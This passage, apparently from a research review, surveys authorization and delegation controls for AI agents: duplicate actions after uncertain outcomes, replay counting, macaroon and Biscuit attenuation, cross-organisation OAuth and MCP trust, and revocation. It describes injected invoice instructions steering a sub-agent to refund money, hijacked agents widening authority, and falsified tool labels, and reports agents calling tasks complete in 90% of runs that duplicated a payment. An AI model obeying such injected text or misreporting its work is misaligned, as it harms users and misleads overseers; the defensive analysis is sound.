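Xu and colleagues measured how often agents request the same action again when its outcome is uncertain. They tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and messages, with four kinds of uncertain outcome. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after delegation or a restart. Overall rates ranged from 36% to 44% across the three families.

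An issuer that tracked only token identifiers blocked every attempt to reuse an old token but created a new one for every equivalent request. The experiment did not measure how often deployed agents pay twice, because the researchers set up an uncertain outcome in every run. In practice, most payments presumably return a clear answer.

Duplication also depends on whether the agent can check if its first attempt succeeded. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, tested nine recent models on six simulated services, most of which let agents look up earlier actions. After a lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. Li had instructed them to perform each action exactly once. In a separate comparison of six models, removing that instruction raised the duplication rate from 12% to 22% for failures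 that a lookup could resolve.

Checking first does not help if the original request is still on its way. The agent finds no payment and sends a second request, and then both arrive. The same strong models duplicated 56% of actions in this situation. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem unless there is a known limit on the delay. Suppose that in one case the request is lost, and in another it will arrive tomorrow. Today, the agent sees the same thing in both cases. If it always completes the task today when the request is lost, it must send a second request, so it will also send one when the first is only late.

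Waiting reduces the risk but takes time. With simulated delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a rule based on a maximum delay of one hour produced exactly one action in 84% of runs, and these took 50 minutes on average. When a program automatically attached idempotency keys, 94% of runs produced exactly one action, in 1.5 minutes.

Agents generally used keys when they could. When Li changed the services so that every non-idempotent action accepted a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had either sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the second. CapLease avoids both mistakes by calculating the key from the ledger's record, so the model doesn't choose it.

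People cannot rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, wrap each tool in a small program that combines a lookup with a key. The program repeats a call only if the lookup shows that the action did not happen. In 300 simulated runs with one model and two tasks, this significantly reduced duplicates. The key is a hash of the agent's identifier, the action, its contents and a time period. The program reuses the key when it repeats a call, but a second agent taking over the task would generate a different one, as would the same agent starting again much later. The receiving service could not match the new key to the first request, so only the lookup would protect Ana.

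### How the controls compare

Xu and colleagues next ran nine arrangements on 282 workflows, each containing four failures. They included three published systems, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, which check an agent's privileges or where the values in a request came from. They also included SUDP, the protocol in which a custodian uses a secret only after a signed approval. The percentages show how often each arrangement let the failure through:

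| Control | Unauthorised first action | Details changed after approval | New token for a used approval | Same token or grant used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use count only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
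| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are designed to check whether an action is allowed. They don't count how often an agent has used each approval, so they allow every repeat.

In the SUDP test, an equivalent request received a new grant under the same confirmation. Ordinarily, though, Ana's passkey signs a new random value for each grant, so the agent would have to ask her again. Yu and colleagues also allow another agent to act as the authorizer, and a program in that role might issue a second grant without asking anyone. The 100% figure is therefore relevant to such automated approval, but probably not to a system where a person signs every grant.

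Xu and colleagues built the Server Ledger to find out which part of CapLease provides the protection. It stores the same records and follows the same steps, but the agent receives only a reference to its record instead of a manifest. It matched CapLease in every replay test, so the stored count, not the token's format, prevents semantic replay. A company that already runs a central authorisation server could add the count there. CapLease's manifest may still be useful when separate components need to read the terms of an approval.

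CapLease also stayed within budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 uses in 7,896 tests. In another 12,000 tests, the researchers killed and restarted processes at twelve points and found no duplicate actions as long as the receiving system honoured the key. Issuing, preparing and committing took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

A refusal can leave an agent unable to finish its task. Of 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when the system simply refused a request, 37 when it gave a structured explanation, and 55 when they used the reason to make a new plan.

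### Backups, wording and wrong labels

The ledger has to recognise when two requests describe the same action, even if an agent writes "500" in one and "500.00" in the other. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool that convert equivalent requests to one form. They tested these on 648 pairs of requests, half of them equivalent. The rules reduced the share of equivalent pairs that were missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never treated two different actions as the same. Someone has to write and maintain such rules for every new tool.

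Restoring an old copy of the database can also undo the count. If an administrator restores the ledger from a backup made before Ana's payment, her slot returns to "issued" and an agent can use it again. Xu and colleagues assume this never happens. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a widely used store for secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a saved copy of the database.

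Incorrect tool descriptions can defeat CapLease before it starts counting, because the authority check in front of it relies on a trusted description of what each tool does. Across 9,584 security cases, correct descriptions led to no unsafe actions. When the researchers marked tools with side effects as read-only, 97.1% of the cases became unsafe. Treating outside content as carrying the user's authority made 94.1% unsafe, and leaving out the organisation's policy made 1.5% unsafe. The researchers designed these cases to test the check, so the percentages do not measure how often such errors cause harm in practice.

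MCP lets the operator of a tool server label its tools as read-only or idempotent. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls these labels hints, and requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and is unsafe to repeat, so a missing label is less dangerous than a false one. Authentication can stop an attacker from changing a label, but it cannot correct a mistake by the person who wrote the tool's description. In Xu and colleagues' test, software that relied on unsigned labels accepted all 27 high-risk tools with falsified labels, while software that required authenticated descriptions rejected them all.

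## How can authority pass from agent to agent without growing?

Suppose Ana's company has given the travel agent a bearer token for its whole account with the booking firm, covering payments, refunds and stored passport details. The agent needs a payment sub-agent to pay one deposit, and the easiest way is to send it a copy of the token. An attacker who takes over the sub-agent can then use the whole account. Even if nobody takes it over, an invoice might contain a hidden instruction to refund a colleague's trip to a new card. If the sub-agent followed it, the firm would accept the request because the token covers refunds.

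Dantuluri and Sundi built a test system on this pattern. The main agent passes one broad token unchanged to its sub-agents, and nothing outside the agents checks how they use it. Both kinds of misuse succeeded.

The travel agent can give the sub-agent less authority than it has itself in several ways. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes how an intermediary can make requests on the other party's behalf, ask for a new, narrower credential, or derive a narrower one from the credential it already holds.

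### What counts as narrower

Attenuation needs a rule for combining scopes. Muruaga defines a scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that an agent may not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the result is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent gets only what both scopes permit, and must obey the prohibitions in both. For example:

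| | Travel agent | Payment sub-agent | After delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Ana's trip, a colleague's trip | Ana's trip | Ana's trip |
| Actions | read invoice, pay, send message | read invoice, pay, refund, send message | read invoice, pay, send message |
| Data | prices, passport details | prices | prices |
| Forbidden pairs | read invoice + send message | pay + refund | both pairs |

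The sub-agent cannot issue refunds for Ana's trip because the travel agent had no right to issue them. The ban on combining payments with refunds therefore restricts nothing more, but the other ban still applies.

The formula works only if both scopes use the same terms. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a framework for delegation rules, notes that attenuation needs an agreed ordering of scopes, which differs between fields. Only someone who knows both systems can tell whether "change-itinerary" at the airline is narrower than "manage-booking" at the booking firm. *AI Identity* found that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so a verifier often cannot detect that a handover widened one. The categories also have to be fine enough. If "pay" covers both hotel deposits and gift cards, an agent given permission to pay a deposit can also buy gift cards.

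### Asking the issuer for a new token

In token exchange, the issuer makes the narrower token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, specify the request, which for Ana's deposit could work like this:

1. The travel agent sends the issuer two tokens. The subject token represents Ana, and the actor token identifies the payment sub-agent. The travel agent also names the server and scope it wants.
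2. The issuer checks both tokens. Ana's token may have a "may_act" field that identifies who can act for her, and the issuer can use it to decide whether to accept the sub-agent.
3. The issuer returns a new token with Ana as the subject, the sub-agent as the current actor, and a scope such as "pay-booking-812".

If the travel agent leaves out the actor token, the new token can only impersonate Ana.

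The standard does not require the new scope to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but they leave the decision to each issuer's policy. An issuer could follow the standard and return a token that permits more than the one it received. The exchange also leaves the original token valid, so an attacker who takes over the travel agent still has all of that agent's authority. If the issuer does not authenticate whoever makes the request, a thief can exchange one stolen token for others.

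Implementations also describe the acting party in different ways. McGuinness (2026) attributes this to the lack of a consistent profile across token types and drafts one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

Every handover needs a request to the issuer, so agents cannot delegate while the issuer is unreachable. But this also lets the issuer compare the old and new scopes in one place and refuse a handover.

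### Macaroons: limits that a holder can add but not remove

A macaroon is a token that its holder can add limits to without contacting anyone. The service that will receive the requests creates the token, so here the booking firm both issues and verifies it. Each limit is a *caveat*, a condition that must be true whenever somebody uses the token. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Someone without the key cannot feasibly compute the code for a new message or work out the key from a code.

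The firm chooses a secret root key K and a public identifier, id, and computes

sig₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Each new caveat then uses the previous signature as its key:

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the last signature. For Ana's trip, the firm adds a price limit before giving the macaroon to the travel agent, which adds a second limit for the sub-agent:

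| Holder | Caveats | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Booking firm | none | sig₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
| Travel agent | price ≤ 500 | sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "price ≤ 500") |
| Payment sub-agent | price ≤ 500; booking = 812 | sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "booking = 812") |

When the sub-agent sends its macaroon with a payment, the firm recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with sig₂. It also checks that both caveats are true of the request. An attacker who controls the sub-agent might try to gain authority in several ways:

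- *Removing "booking = 812"* requires sig₁, which belongs to the macaroon with only the first caveat. The sub-agent has sig₂ and cannot work back from it.
- *Changing 500 to 900* requires sig₀, which never left the firm.
- *Adding "price ≤ 900"* is easy, because the sub-agent can use sig₂ to compute the next signature. But every caveat must be true, so the limit of 500 still applies.

Adding a condition, or caveat, to a macaroon can never permit more, so nobody has to decide whether a new limit is narrower than an old one. The firm must still understand each caveat, and under Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, it refuses the request if it cannot confirm that every caveat is true.

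A caveat can also require proof from another service. The travel agent might require that the company's approval service has confirmed the payment. The sub-agent must then fetch a second macaroon, called a discharge, from that service and send both to the firm. The caveat contains two encrypted copies of a new key, one for the approval service and one for the firm, so the firm can verify the discharge without a direct relationship with the approval service. The sub-agent binds the discharge to the main macaroon before sending them. Otherwise, a counterfeit booking site that received them could reuse the discharge for its own requests.

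Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so a thief can use a copy within its limits unless a caveat requires further proof. They also let an agent narrow its authority before passing it on, but don't require it to. If a careless or hijacked travel agent passes on its own macaroon unchanged, the sub-agent gets the same authority as the travel agent.

### Chains that anyone can verify

Only a service that knows the root key can verify a macaroon. If the airline and the hotel also had to check Ana's macaroon, the firm would have to give them that key, and either company could then create macaroons with any authority it liked. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this restriction to make macaroons fast and easy to adopt, and outlined a variant that uses public keys. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives the danger of sharing the root key as one reason for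 developing Biscuit, a token format that also lets holders add limits but uses public-key signatures.

A Biscuit token is a chain of blocks, and the issuer signs the first one with its root key. According to the library's documentation on Docs.rs, each signature covers the block's contents and the public key for the next block. To add further limits, the holder signs a new block with the matching private key, then passes on only the newest private key. A recipient cannot delete the last block and use the shorter chain, because that would require the previous private key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain but cannot use that key to forge a token.

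Prakash uses Biscuit for the Agent Identity Protocol's multi-step tokens. The first block identifies who is granting the authority and sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers (three by default). Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with the recipient's name, narrower limits and a reason for the handover. In one example, a main agent with a 5-dollar budget and access to every tool gives a research agent 50 cents and only the search and browsing tools. The research agent then gives a temporary helper 10 cents and only the search tool. The verifier evaluates the rules in all the blocks together, so a later block cannot cancel an earlier limit.

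Prakash measured the cost of the chained tokens in two programming languages, Python and Rust:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Token size before any handover | 444 bytes (Python), 520 bytes (Rust) |
| Added by each handover | about 340 to 380 bytes |
| Token size after five handovers | 2,196 bytes (Python), 2,448 bytes (Rust) |
| Time to verify after five handovers | 0.45 ms (Python), 0.75 ms (Rust) |
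| Added to a tool call that took 0.30 ms | 0.18 ms |
| Added to a two-agent task that took 2,749 ms | 2.35 ms, or 0.086% |

These overheads are small, and the largest token fits easily in a web request's headers. But all the tests ran on one machine, and the two-agent task, which used the live model Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran only ten times.

In the security tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attempts, 100 for each of six attacks. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six attacks. They missed handovers beyond the permitted number and handovers with an empty reason field, but the JWTs in the comparison had no rules against either, since those rules come from the protocol. Repeating each attack 100 times also adds little evidence when the check always returns the same result. The reason field is a weak safeguard because a hijacked agent can fill it with any text.

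### A broker that narrows each handover

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker combines token exchange with macaroon-style limits:

1. Ana logs in, and the travel agent receives a token that traces its authority to her. Each agent also has its own workload identity.
2. When the travel agent delegates, the broker creates a new, short-lived token with narrower limits and ties it to the payment sub-agent's identity. Only the sub-agent can use this token or delegate it further.
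3. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model.

The sub-agent therefore cannot use a copy of the travel agent's own token, as long as the broker can tell the two agents apart. A hijacked travel agent might still ask the broker to delegate all the authority that the travel agent holds.

Dantuluri and Sundi measured how far an attacker could get in 2,000 randomly generated delegation scenarios, using a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each combining a tool with a resource. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in every scenario with a shared bearer token, but with the broker it could reach exactly the actions in its task, an average of 1.5. The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a limit or using a token derived from a revoked one. On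 a laptop, each decision took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield. They built the baseline themselves, used no live model in the test, and have not released the broker's code. The main result follows almost directly from the set-up, since 8,100 is the size of the environment they chose and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they generated. They emphasize the ratio less than the fact that a compromised sub-agent's reach depends on its task and does not grow with the company's systems. This should be true of any broker that checks every call correctly.

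The experiment does not show whether an agent could finish real work with one or two permitted actions. The 200,000 forgeries mainly test for programming mistakes, because a random guess has almost no chance of matching an HMAC. The timings cover only the broker's own work and exclude the network delays that a broker on another machine would add.

### Harm within narrow limits

The 480-dollar booking at the attacker's hotel would pass the checks in all of these designs. Several narrow tokens can also add up to too much authority. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both agents stay within their limits, but together they buy two. In Prakash's protocol, the budget limits each token separately and the verifier does not track total spending, so two branches of a delegation chain could each spend Ana's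 full 500 dollars. A shared ledger like the one that prevents semantic replay would prevent this.

Another response is to put more of the task's details into the permission. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that an OAuth scope can allow an agent to make transfers but cannot limit it to sending 100 dollars to Bob. A later OAuth extension lets scopes include such values, but each call then needs its own scope, and the user must confirm every step. The paper's alternative, PAuth, derives the permitted operations from the user's stated task, including how a value in one call depends on the result of another. For Ana, the rule might require the payment to equal the price the firm quoted. This would stop injected text from changing the amount, but might not stop it from steering the agent to the attacker's hotel.

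### Who chooses the scope?

Someone still has to turn a request such as "book me a trip" into limits that a computer can check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies this step, rather than the token format, as the unresolved problem. A scope such as "files.read" does not specify the purpose, the relevant documents, who may receive them or when the task ends. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating a user's instructions into structured permissions that people can review and audit.

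Other researchers have tried to automate the choice. Some systems, such as CAPMAS, which uses macaroons, match permissions to the meaning of the task. MiniScope, as Zhou and Zhang describe it, works out the permissions that a proposed plan needs. They point out that the plan itself may require too much. For example, an agent could analyse approved records locally or send a larger set to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission requested for it, even though the first would do the job with less disclosure. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for an adequate plan π whose required permissions fit within the current grant, written A(π) ⊆ G, and to request more only if it finds none.

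A well-chosen limit can also be lost when the issuer creates the token. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a policy allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the issuer creates a token that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service then validates the token correctly and delivers the message to anyone the agent names.

Even for a fixed set of operations, there may be no single narrowest scope. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xin Xu (2026) examined the permission tables that Google publishes for its services and those that Microsoft publishes for Graph, its interface to business data and accounts. One grant counts as smaller than another only if it permits some but not all of the same operations and nothing else. By this test, 29.8% to 33.3% of the Graph tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks had two or more minimal grants, none of which contained another.

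For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something, and the other covers 565, 61 of which change something. The safer choice depends on whether the company worries more about exposure or about unwanted changes. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages do not measure how often agents face this choice in practice.

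Xu also asked six leading models to choose the grant with the least additional authority from lists that included unnecessarily large ones. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was no worse than the one chosen on any measure of risk and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, changes and services a grant covered, and whether it included administrative functions. Every option was sufficient for the task, so the test did not cover agents that write their own requests and might ask for too little.

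Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Ana probably could not judge between two sets of several hundred operations, so an administrator at her company would have to set the policy in advance.

### Limits that block useful work

If a scope leaves out something the task needs, the agent must find another way, ask for more access or give up. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to choose narrower scopes for sub-agents. In its case study, a main agent had to decide whether satellite images and other evidence justified a reported boundary change. The main agent gave the images, the survey measurements and the legal definition to separate sub-agents. The trained model allowed them fewer tools and less of the workspace than the original model did, and the task still succeeded. This single illustrative case does not show how often narrow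 scopes make agents fail.

An agent can also start with little authority and ask for more as it learns what the task requires. Zhou and Zhang suggest approving limited exploration first and treating any expansion as a separate request. Permissions an agent acquires step by step could add up to more than the whole task needs, but Xu found this rarely happened with Google's permissions. In 23,448 simulated workflows, choosing the narrowest grant at each step produced a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Microsoft's published table lacks the information needed for the same test.

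Asking for more authority takes time and may interrupt a person. To reduce the number of prompts, Zhou and Zhang propose grouping related operations under one approval and reusing it while its conditions still hold. Such an approval carries the same risk as a standing grant.

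## How does one organisation come to trust another's agent, and withdraw that trust?

The booking firm has to decide whether to trust the party that set a token's limits, however narrow those limits are. The firm and Ana's company are separate trust domains because each has its own issuer. A valid signature shows which key signed the token, but the firm still has to know whose key it is. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that a typical MCP connection involves more than a user and an application, and may cross several organisations.

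Before the firm accepts the travel agent, it needs to establish four things:

| What the firm must know | Possible evidence | Whom the firm relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is calling | A workload identity | Whoever runs the agent's machines |
| Who runs the program | A registration, or a document under a company's domain name | The firm's own records, or the domain name system |
| Who authorised the request | A signed grant that names Ana | Her company's identity provider, the service where she logs in |
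| Whose signing keys to believe | Keys exchanged in advance or published at a known address | The contract between the companies, or the domain name system |

One kind of evidence cannot replace another. For example, a workload identity shows that the company's program is calling, but not that Ana asked it to book anything. Many organisations cannot yet show even which program is calling. *AI Identity* cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If the travel agent and ten other programs use the same key, the firm cannot tell which of them is calling.

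### Proving which program is calling

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving identities to running programs. SPIRE is software that issues these identities. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, list the pair as one way to identify agents. At Ana's company, it could work like this:

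1. An administrator registers the properties that a program must have to count as the travel agent, such as a particular container image in the company's cloud account.
2. On each machine, a local SPIRE program proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is running on.
3. The travel agent starts and asks the local program for an identity. The local program looks up the agent's properties and compares them with the registered ones. This check is called attestation.
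4. If the properties match, SPIRE gives the agent a short-lived identity document containing its name. The document is either a certificate with a private key or a signed JWT.
5. Before the document expires, SPIRE automatically issues a new one. This is called rotation.

The agent gets its identity without a stored password, so a thief cannot find one in a configuration file. A stolen private key stops being useful when the certificate expires. The JWT version is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can replay it until it expires. To check either version, the booking firm needs the public keys of the company's SPIRE server, which the two companies can exchange in advance.

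Prakash reports that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production. For permanent services, he considers it stronger than his own protocol, but he thinks it suits single-task agents poorly because it needs dedicated servers and issues certificates too slowly. He gives no measurements of that delay. The need for dedicated servers is easier to confirm and matters most to small companies.

Dantuluri and Sundi let an attacker present a stolen token along with the victim's workload identity. Their broker could not distinguish the attacker from the victim and accepted the request. Key binding was therefore only as strong as the attestation used to establish the workload's identity.

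An attacker could get that identity by copying the private key or by running code that passes attestation. Suppose the administrator has registered the travel agent as "any program under this user account". The payment sub-agent runs under the same account, so an intruder who controls it can get the travel agent's identity from SPIRE. Registering a specific container image would prevent this, but not an attack from inside the travel agent's own container. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote their broker in about 160 lines of Python and used SPIFFE-style identities, so their test does not measure how hard it is to get an identity from a real SPIRE installation.

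### Identity documents and hijacked domains

A company can also publish its agents' identities on its own website. In Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, an agent's identifier can be a domain name and a path. The verifier converts this to a web address and downloads a document with the agent's public keys, their start and end dates, the permitted number of handovers and an expiry date. The booking firm can therefore check a signature from an agent it has never dealt with and see which domain the agent belongs to.

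MCP now identifies client applications in a similar way. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an agent can use a web address as its client ID, and the issuer downloads a description of the agent from that address. The July 2026 revision recommends this method and deprecates an older one in which a client registered itself with each issuer.

Both methods depend on control of the domain. An attacker who hijacks the domain of Ana's company can publish a document with the attacker's own key, and can probably also get a valid certificate for the website, because certificate authorities often check only that the applicant controls the domain. The document's signature protects only a firm that already has the genuine key.

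Such a firm will notice the change, but companies also change keys for good reasons. Prakash's protocol lets an old and a new key overlap for a time. The firm could require the old key to sign the document that introduces the new one, which would stop a hijacker who lacks the old key. This requirement would also shut out a company that had lost its old key, until somebody confirmed the new one another way, such as by phoning a known contact.

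For temporary sub-agents, Prakash uses the public key itself as the identifier. The verifier doesn't have to look anything up, so there is no domain to hijack. But the sub-agent can't change its key without becoming a different agent, and the identifier doesn't show who runs the sub-agent. The firm accepts the payment sub-agent only because the travel agent signed a block naming it.

### Exchanging a grant between two issuers

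In the simplest arrangement, the booking firm accepts tokens directly from the issuer at Ana's company. If the firm wants only its own issuer to create tokens for its servers, the two issuers need a way to work together. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with a second OAuth standard to do this:

1. The travel agent finds the address of the booking firm's issuer, for example from information the firm publishes.
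2. It sends Ana's existing token to her company's issuer and asks for a grant addressed to the firm's issuer.
3. The company's issuer checks its policy and returns the grant, which is a signed JWT.
4. The agent presents the grant to the firm's issuer.
5. The firm's issuer checks the signature and the audience, identifies Ana and returns its own access token.
6. The agent uses that token to make the booking.

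In step 5, the firm relies on the company's public key and on the company's right to issue such grants. Even with the correct key for Ana's company, the firm should refuse a grant from that company that names another customer's employee. The firm can configure the trusted keys itself or download them from an address that the company's issuer publishes. If it downloads them, it is again exposed to a domain hijack.

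Either issuer can change the token's contents. Ana may have different usernames at the two companies, and her company may want to leave out details the firm doesn't need. Schwenkschuster and colleagues say issuers need to check that the requested scope gives no more privilege than the original token, a check that ordinary token exchange leaves to local policy. But they do not define a format for the translated fields. If Ana's company writes "max-500-usd" and the firm's issuer does not recognise it, the limit may not reach the firm's booking server.

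The grant is a bearer token, so a thief could present it to the firm's issuer and get an access token. The draft recommends addressing each grant to one issuer, which prevents the booking firm from passing Ana's grant on to the airline's issuer. It also suggests giving each grant a short lifetime, allowing it to be used only once, and requiring the agent to authenticate itself to the firm.

This draft is close to becoming a standard. Version 17 appeared on 19 July 2026, and by 21 August it was in the queue for final editing before publication. The IETF lists many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an identity server.

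### When both sides already trust one identity provider

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies some of the details for a common case. Suppose Ana already uses her company login to sign in to the booking firm's website. The firm therefore trusts the company's identity provider to identify her, and the draft extends this trust to requests from her agent.

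Ana logs in to the travel agent through her company's identity provider, which gives the agent a signed statement of her identity. The agent exchanges this statement for a grant that names Ana, the firm's issuer and the agent's client ID at the firm. It then presents the grant to the firm's issuer with its own credentials, so another registered client cannot use a stolen copy. The agent can also ask the identity provider to tie the grant to the agent's key. The provider might ignore this request without reporting an error, so Parecki and colleagues advise the agent to check that the grant contains the key.

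Ana's company decides in advance which agents can act for its staff at the booking firm and with which scopes, so Ana does not have to approve anything there. The booking firm's issuer can still narrow or refuse a request. Every new grant goes through the company's identity provider, so an administrator can see the connection and stop issuing grants. In ordinary OAuth, the identity provider does not see when Ana connects one application to another. However, if the administrator sets a scope too wide, it applies to every employee, and Ana never sees a screen where she might question it.

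The design does little for agents from unknown organisations, because the firm must already trust the identity provider and be able to match that provider's users to accounts. It also does not settle how to handle sub-agents. An agent can send a token that identifies the acting party, but the draft does not define how the identity provider should check that token or whether the grant should name the party. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client might combine Ana's genuine token with an unrelated agent's token to overstate what that agent is allowed to do. Without such rules, the firm may know that the travel agent's application is acting for Ana, but not that the payment sub-agent made the request. The draft reached version 04 in May 2026 and is still under discussion in an IETF working group.

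### How an agent finds an issuer through MCP

Trust also has to run the other way. Before the travel agent sends Ana to a login page, it must find the right issuer for the booking firm. The July 2026 revision of MCP tightened the rules for this. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) dates the release to 28 July and reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's development kits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) sets out the first three steps below, and the general authorisation rules add the last two:

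1. The agent sends the firm's MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and may include the address of a document about itself. If not, the agent looks in standard locations.
2. The document lists one or more issuers, and the agent chooses one.
3. The agent downloads the issuer's own description from an address based on the issuer's name. If the name in the description is not identical, the agent must reject it.
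4. The agent records the issuer's name before it sends Ana to log in.
5. When the login response arrives, the agent compares any issuer name in it with the recorded one before sending the temporary code anywhere.

Step 3 stops a dishonest site from publishing a description in an honest issuer's name. Step 5 prevents a mix-up when the agent works with several issuers. Without it, a dishonest issuer might get the agent to send it a code from an honest one.

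The protection in step 5 is incomplete because issuers are not yet required to include their name in the response. An agent must reject a response without the name if the issuer has announced that it includes one, but otherwise the agent proceeds. A future revision is expected to make the name mandatory.

The Model Context Protocol project (2026) also tied client credentials to the issuer that provided them. The agent must store the credentials under that issuer's name and never use them with another issuer. If the booking firm switches to a new issuer, the agent has to register again with that issuer. A compromised MCP server therefore cannot collect the agent's existing credentials by naming a new issuer.

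These checks show that the parts of a login belong together, but not that the issuer is honest. A counterfeit booking site can name its own issuer, publish a matching description and pass every check. To prevent this, Ana's company could list the servers and issuers its agents may use. If the agents connect only through the grant in Parecki and colleagues' draft, the company's identity provider can enforce the list by refusing a grant for any other issuer.

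### Withdrawing trust

Suppose Ana's company discovers at 09:04 that an attacker has taken over the travel agent. The company and the booking firm can withdraw trust at several levels:

| What they withdraw | Who acts | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One access token | The issuer that created it | Requests to servers that ask the issuer about the token | Requests to servers that check only the signature and expiry time |
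| A delegation chain | The broker that recorded the chain | The token and everything derived from it, at that broker | Tokens that another organisation's issuer created |
| One agent's registration | Either company's issuer | New grants or new tokens for that agent | Access tokens it already has |
| A whole company's access | The booking firm | New tokens based on the company's grants | Access tokens the firm has already issued |

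A server that only checks tokens offline accepts a revoked token until it expires, because revocation doesn't change the token's signature or expiry time. Ana's token, revoked at 09:04, would therefore work until 09:10. If the firm's server checks every request with the issuer, it can refuse the next one after 09:04, but each request takes longer and fails when the issuer is unavailable. The server could also download a list of revoked tokens every five minutes. With downloads at 09:00 and 09:05, it would accept Ana's token for one minute after revocation. In general, the delay with a list is the time until the next download or the token's remaining life, whichever is shorter.

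Prakash's protocol relies on offline checks and short expiry times. An identity document may name a list of revoked keys, but neither of his two implementations requires verifiers to check it.

Revoking a whole chain of tokens is easiest when every call passes through one system. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker records which token each new one came from, so revoking the travel agent's token also invalidates the payment sub-agent's. This can fail between organisations, because the booking firm's issuer creates a new token that the company's broker cannot revoke. The firm would have to record which grant led to which token and agree to revoke that token when the company withdraws the grant.

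Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise the firm's issuer not to give the agent a refresh token, because the agent could use it to keep getting access at the firm after Ana had logged out or her company had revoked the agent's permission. Without a refresh token, the agent has to return to the company for a new grant once the old one is no longer usable, and the company can refuse.

The benefit depends on how long the firm's access tokens last. In Parecki and colleagues' worked example of an AI agent, the grant expires after one minute but the resulting access token lasts 24 hours. The numbers are illustrative, but a firm that copied them and checked tokens offline could keep accepting a hijacked agent for almost a day after the agent's own company had cut it off.

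Another option is to remove the agent's account at the booking firm. Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM for this, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. SCIM doesn't handle authorisation, so the firm would still need to cancel the agent's existing tokens.

### Shared signals between organisations

The company also has to tell the firm that something is wrong. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, calls for real-time signals between organisations, so that revocation in one domain ends access in the others. Kolhe works on agent products at Okta, which sells tools for this, and bases the argument on the Drift breach.

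The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework already defines a way for one organisation to send another signed messages about events such as a revoked session or a disabled account. Kolhe therefore overstates the gap by attributing the three-day delay in notifying Cloudflare to a missing protocol. The receiver still has to subscribe to the messages, match the person or agent in them to its own records, and cancel the right tokens.

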